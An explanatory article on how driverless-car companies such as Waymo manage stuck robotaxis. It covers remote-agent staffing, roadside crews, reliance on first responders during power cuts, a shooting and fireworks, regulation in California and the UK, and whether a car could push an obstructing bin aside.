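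Waymo's agents take requests from a common pool, so if they answered strictly in order, a robotaxi stuck behind a bin in Phoenix would also wait five minutes because of a power cut in San Francisco. The company can avoid this by sorting the requests. It could also have one agent answer for every car at the same junction, starting with the car at the front, because answering the third car in a line doesn't help if the first two can't move.

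Waymo would need 250 agents to keep up with 500 requests a minute, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Reducing requests is cheaper. If each car sent one request every eight minutes, 1,000 cars would send 125 a minute, which 70 agents could handle. The blackout marker reduces requests, but it also removes a human check that Waymo once thought worthwhile. Zoox says it will run fewer cars when its agents get too busy, which works if it does so before the queue builds up.

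A marker for blackouts helps only with dark traffic signals. After an earthquake, the cars might meet fallen walls, burst water mains and crowds, and each would require a different decision from the remote agents. Axios warned that such a disaster could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen. The agents would then face harder requests, which take more than 30 seconds, when the most cars needed help.

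### How often the cars ask

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles request help. His office had also asked how often an agent's answer changes what the car does. Waymo replied that these figures are trade secrets and would help its competitors. May Mobility said that each company counts differently, so the numbers could be misleading.

Waymo also argues that the raw number of requests is not very informative, because most need no answer. That's a fair point, but it is a reason to publish the number of answered requests as well. A regulator could address May Mobility's objection by defining what counts as a request.

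Nobody outside Waymo can tell from the published figures how often its cars need remote help. The cars drove about 4 million miles a week in early 2026, or nearly 24,000 miles an hour. If a request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer at most 8,400 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. A car that needed help that often would depend heavily on people. But if the cars needed help only every 300 miles, one agent could handle the average load for the whole fleet, and the others would mostly be there for busy periods and other tasks.

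Motional came closest to giving a figure relevant to the bin. In 2022 about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual static obstacles, and by 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%. The company credits better lane changes and avoidance manoeuvres. Requests about static obstacles must have fallen by more than 99% if the cars asked about everything else as often as before, but by only about 93% if those other requests became ten times as frequent. We can't tell from the shares alone which is closer to what happened. Markey's report notes that Motional typically operates with a human supervisor in the car, so its experience may not carry over to empty robotaxis.

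The frequency of requests also determines how many agents a growing fleet needs. Waymo had some 3,000 cars in February 2026 and nearly 4,000 by the summer. If the number of agents stayed at 70, requests per car would have to fall by about a quarter to keep each agent's workload the same. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen materially and that it expects this to continue, but it hasn't said by how much.

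## Clearing the road in person

Suppose the wind has blown over several bins, blocking a narrow street from kerb to kerb. A robotaxi can't get past, and a remote agent has no path to suggest. Anyone nearby could roll the bins onto the pavement in about a minute, so nearly all of the delay comes from waiting for someone to do it.

| Who could act | How soon | What they risk | Duty to help |
|---|---|---|---|
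| Passenger | At once, if the car has one | Stepping into traffic | None |
| Bystander | At once, if anyone is about | Stepping into traffic | Generally none |
| Company crew | Depends on distance and traffic | Passing cars, and a robotaxi that may set off | What the employer and its permits require |
| Towing firm | As for a crew, plus time to find the car | Passing cars | Only after accepting the job |
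| Police or fire crew | Quickly, if already there | Reaching another emergency late | To the public, not to the company |
| Road authority | Usually last, after somebody reports the problem | Passing cars | Often a legal one |

The quickest person to clear an obstruction is usually a passenger, but Waymo's cars recently drove nearly half of their Californian miles without a passenger. A passenger may also be a child, or too frail to move a full bin. In England and Wales, section 150 of the Highways Act 1980 requires the highway authority to remove obstructions, whatever their cause. If it fails to, a magistrates' court can order it to act but must allow at least 24 hours, which is too long for waiting traffic.

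In most of the published cases, somebody had to move the robotaxi itself. Driving it away frees the vehicles behind it but leaves any bins in the road for the next driver.

### Open doors and tow trucks

The smallest of these jobs is shutting a door that a passenger has left ajar, since Waymo's cars may not drive with a door open. The car plays a message over a loudspeaker asking anyone nearby to close it, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*, which draws on Washington Post reporting. Waymo also pays tow truck drivers more than $20 a door through an app called Honk. According to Blasting News (2026), it uses gig workers from the delivery company DoorDash to close doors too.

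Towing Waymo's cars pays less well than it seems. One towing operator told the Post that Waymo doesn't share a car's exact location, so finding it can take from 10 minutes to an hour. Waymo offers $60 to $80 for a tow, but its cars have all-wheel drive and need a flatbed tow, which normally costs a lot more. A towing firm can turn the job down, and is most likely to do so on a busy night, when other customers pay better.

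Jalopnik suggests that future robotaxis may have doors that close themselves. A bin in the road would still need someone to move it. If a company can use a car's loudspeaker to ask a stranger to shut a door, it could also ask one to roll a bin aside, though there may be nobody around at four in the morning. By asking, the company would be inviting someone into the road, and would arguably bear some responsibility if a passing driver hit them.

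### How fast a crew can come

Waymo also has its own roadside staff, who wear yellow vests and can drive its cars by hand. On a help page, Waymo promises riders that if a car can't continue, the team will arrive "within a few minutes" and drive them to their destination. The company would not disclose the team's size, according to Blasting News' *Waymo, robotaxi in panne* (2026), so outsiders can't check whether the promise is realistic.

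If n crews are scattered at random over an area A, the average straight-line distance from a stuck car to the nearest crew is

distance ≈ ½ × √(A / n).

San Francisco covers about 120 square kilometres. The table assumes that streets make each trip 30% longer than the straight line and that the nearest crew is always free. The slower speed stands for heavy congestion.

| Crews on duty | Average trip at 20 km/h | Average trip at 3 km/h |
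|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 minutes | 71 minutes |
| 16 | 5 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 50 | 3 minutes | 20 minutes |

Because of the square root, halving the trip takes four times as many crews. Waymo could do better than the table by stationing crews where its cars usually get stuck. Even so, averaging "a few minutes" across a whole city requires a lot of people, most of whom would be idle most of the time.

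The one published average is much longer, at about 20 minutes to resolve a robotaxi delay. It comes from Missy Cummings, the engineering professor who had called for regulation of remote help. GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли* reports her figure in a summary of a Fast Company investigation, which reviewed hundreds of pages of records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. The summary doesn't explain how she calculated it. The true average may be lower, because delays that end before anyone complains are unlikely to appear in city records.

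A roadside crew's arrival doesn't always solve the problem. In 2021 a Waymo minivan got stuck at a junction in Chandler, Arizona, with a passenger filming from inside. The Verge (2021) reported that when the crew reached it, the minivan drove off, then pulled over and completely blocked a three-lane road. The software has changed a great deal since then, but anyone who walks up to a stopped robotaxi still needs a reliable way to keep it stopped.

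### When the police do it instead

In March 2026, TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six cases in which first responders had to move Waymo's cars. The count includes only cases that reporters could find, and Waymo refused to give a total.

One of the six began with a fire beside Interstate 280 near Redwood City, California, in August 2025. The Highway Patrol had drivers turn round and leave the freeway against the normal direction of traffic, according to Libero's *I robotaxi Waymo si bloccano, intervengono le forze dell'ordine*. A Waymo with a passenger inside couldn't do this, even with remote help. A company employee called 911 and said "unfortunately our car is not able to turn around", according to TechCrunch. The employee asked for officers to drive the car away and find transport for the passenger. About 30 minutes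 later, Blasting News reports, an officer drove the car to a car park, where a Waymo employee took over.

The passenger could have moved a bin but had no way to drive the car. Waymo's crew would presumably have had to get through the closure to reach the car, while the officers were already on the other side. Calling the officers was probably the fastest solution, though it took half an hour and occupied an officer who was supposed to be managing a fire scene.

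The Austin case went much faster. Early on Sunday 1 March 2026, a Waymo was picking up a passenger near the scene of the mass shooting. It tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, with an ambulance behind it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from a bystander's video:

1. A woman pleads with the car to go, and a man suggests that they need to get into it. Neither can.
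2. A police officer arrives about 30 seconds into the video and scans a QR code on the car's side with his phone, which puts him in touch with Waymo.
3. About 30 seconds later he gets the car open and climbs into the driver's seat.
4. He needs nearly another minute, with Waymo's guidance, to switch off the automated driving system and drive into a parking garage.

Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes. The city's ambulance service said the car had briefly interfered with one ambulance's access and that the officer had followed established protocol, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). That ambulance looked for another route, and police said the delay had no serious consequences. Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports nevertheless called the episode "an unacceptable operational failure".

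Both judgements are defensible. The procedure worked about as well as it could have, because a trained officer was nearby and Waymo answered at once. But it occupied an officer at a shooting for about two minutes, when a human driver told to move would have done so in seconds. It also depended on Waymo answering the phone quickly. During San Francisco's power cut, when a city employee spent 53 minutes on hold, an officer who needed Waymo's help to unlock a car might have waited far longer.

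A car that any bystander could unlock and drive would have been out of the ambulance's way sooner, but it would also be easy to steal. A code that let police and fire crews move the car without a call would be a compromise, as long as it didn't leak. According to GSMinfo, Austin's officers have found a cruder method, which is to knock on an empty car's window to prompt it to contact support.

### Crews in the same traffic jam

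To prepare for San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, Waymo sent an employee to the city's emergency operations centre, agreed to limit where people could hail its cars, and had a team ready to take manual control of stuck ones, The Star reported. The centre received its first reports of stalled Waymos more than two hours before the show began at 9:30 p.m.

The jam then drained the batteries of several of the cars. A robotaxi with a dead battery needs a tow truck, but the trucks couldn't get through the traffic, and the cars stayed where they were for two hours, according to a letter from the city's emergency management department. The stranded cars made the jam worse for everyone else, including the shuttle buses meant to take people home.

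Accounts differ on how many cars were involved. SlashGear wrote of around a dozen, some of which Waymo's roadside crew cleared before tow trucks took others. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) put the number in the dozens, and KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reported more than 30 in a single parking area. Waymo said some cars drove off by themselves once the traffic cleared, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). The company told Gazetteer SF that its roadside team had "worked quickly", but gave no times.

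The table of crew trips shows why preparation on the ground achieved so little. When traffic slows to 3 km/h, the average trip with four crews grows from 11 minutes to more than an hour, and even with 50 crews it would take 20 minutes. Four crews on bicycles, travelling at 15 km/h, could arrive in about 14 minutes. They could then take over a car only if its battery still had charge, and they might have nowhere to drive it until the road cleared.

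Keeping the batteries charged would have been easier than rescuing the cars. If a stationary robotaxi's computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts, four hours in a jam use 12 kilowatt-hours, or about 13% of a 90 kilowatt-hour battery. On those assumed figures, a car runs out of charge only if it enters the crowd with little left. A company could keep cars with low batteries away from big events, or keep its whole fleet away. San Francisco kept robotaxis away from the northern waterfront during Fleet Week that October, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*.

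### Who does the work, and who pays

At San Francisco's hearing of 2 March, Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency management department, complained that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" for Waymo. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), deputy fire chief Patrick Rabbitt said that firefighters can phone Waymo to have a car moved, but sometimes they can't get through or the remote staff can't move it, so the firefighters have to move it themselves.

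The figures for the December power cut don't quite match the complaint. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that Carroll counted at least four junctions where police had to help, whether by moving cars themselves or by phoning Waymo or a towing company. Most of the work for public employees that night was on the phone. GSMinfo reports that city dispatchers spent nearly three hours on calls to the company, while calls to 911 rose by 40%.

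Waymo replied that it had trained 1,000 first responders in San Francisco through an online programme, and more than 30,000 worldwide. It told SFGate that first responders had asked to be able to move its cars, and that it did not want this to become the default. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who had called the hearing, was unimpressed and took the reply to mean that Waymo still expected first responders to do the work and would just train them to do it better. According to the SFCTA, both sides agreed by the end that the company relied too much on first responders. Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers.

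Mahmood's objection is fair, but the training is still worth having. Austin's experience shows that a trained officer can clear a lane in a couple of minutes, which a company crew is unlikely to match unless it is already nearby. Police also help ordinary drivers whose cars have broken down, usually without controversy, but those drivers can usually respond to an officer's shout. William White, an Austin police officer, told Fast Company that Waymos don't always cause trouble, but that when they do, it is much harder to deal with than trouble with a human driver.

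Smith, the legal scholar who wants a stricter standard for stopping, argues that first responders in San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of driverless cars. The subsidy may be small in money terms. In the earlier example, a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis had 80 unresolved blockages a day. If one in 20 needs an officer for 20 minutes, that comes to 80 minutes of police time a day across all the cities the fleet serves, and the cities could bill the company for it. But billing wouldn't solve the timing problem, because robotaxis tend to get stuck at fires, shootings and power cuts, when officers have the least time to spare.

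### What the rules require

According to the California DMV, the state's April 2026 rules require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds, give them access to a manual override, annually update their plans for dealing with emergency crews, and report data on immobilised cars. Assembly Bill 1777, the law behind the 30-second rule, set a deadline of 1 July 2026, three days before the fireworks.

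The department's summary of the rules gives no time limit for getting a stuck car off the road. As summarized, the rules would let a company comply by answering the phone within 30 seconds, even if the car then blocked the lane for two hours waiting for a tow truck. The summary also doesn't specify whether the override must work without the company's help, which would matter a great deal if the hotline were overloaded.

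San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie wants the state to go further. In July he proposed requiring companies to show, before deploying at scale, that they can quickly clear disabled cars from active lanes, according to News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026). He also backs a federal bill from Representative Kevin Mullin that would require a staffed hotline and have regulators write a minimum standard for how emergency medical workers can move a robotaxi, The Star reported. The bill would make rescues like the one in Austin easier, but emergency crews would still have to do them.

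The 2022 summary of *Automated vehicles*, a joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, recommends that a licensed operator oversee every car that has no driver. The operator's staff would have to respond when a car breaks down, crashes or meets a problem it can't deal with. They would usually work remotely, though the Commissions accept that staff could be on the spot in a limited area such as a car park.

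The Commissions also foresaw that many cars could need help at once. They cited examples from 2021, including flash floods, queues at petrol stations and protesters on motorways, and concluded that operators must have enough staff for peak demand, not just average demand. An operator that broke its licence conditions could face civil penalties or lose its authorisation. The summary sets no deadline for clearing a car, but the regulator could include one in each operator's licence, which would set out the operator's responsibilities.

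These measures all deal with the robotaxi, so a company could fully comply by sending someone to back its car out of the street, without moving the bins.

### Could the car push the bin aside?

A car is easily strong enough to push a bin out of the way. A large household bin weighs roughly 15 kilograms empty and perhaps 100 when full. Sliding a full bin on its side takes about 490 newtons if the coefficient of friction with the road is 0.5, while a two-tonne car on dry tarmac can push with more than 10,000 newtons.

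Steering the bin is harder. If the car pushes it squarely, the bin slides along the lane ahead of the car. To get it to the kerb, the car has to push off-centre, which makes the bin spin, and it may roll into the other lane or get wedged under the bumper. Robotaxis also carry sensors low on the bodywork, where the bin would scrape them.

Roboticists study a version of this task called "navigation among movable obstacles". The planning software includes routes that would open if the robot moved something, and compares the effort of pushing with the length of a detour. This research usually takes place indoors, with small, slow robots and boxes or chairs they can safely bump. On a street, the software would also need information about what is behind an obstacle such as a bin, which the vehicle's sensors may not be able to detect.

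The rule for stopping at an object that might be solid also applies to pushing one out of the way. If injuring a person is 100,000 times as bad as leaving the street blocked until help comes, the car should push only when the chance of injury is below about 1 in 100,000. A developer would struggle to show that pushing a bin on a residential street meets that standard, since a child could be crouching behind it. The 2023 incident in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian is also a strong reason to program cars to stay put after any unexpected contact, and a car that pushes bins would need an exception.

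Such an exception can be right, as it was for the Waymo that broke through a crossing gate to get off the tram tracks in San Diego. A robotaxi might also be justified in nudging an empty plastic bin at walking pace if it had a clear view of the bin and an ambulance was behind it. Without an emergency, a passer-by could easily move the bin instead.
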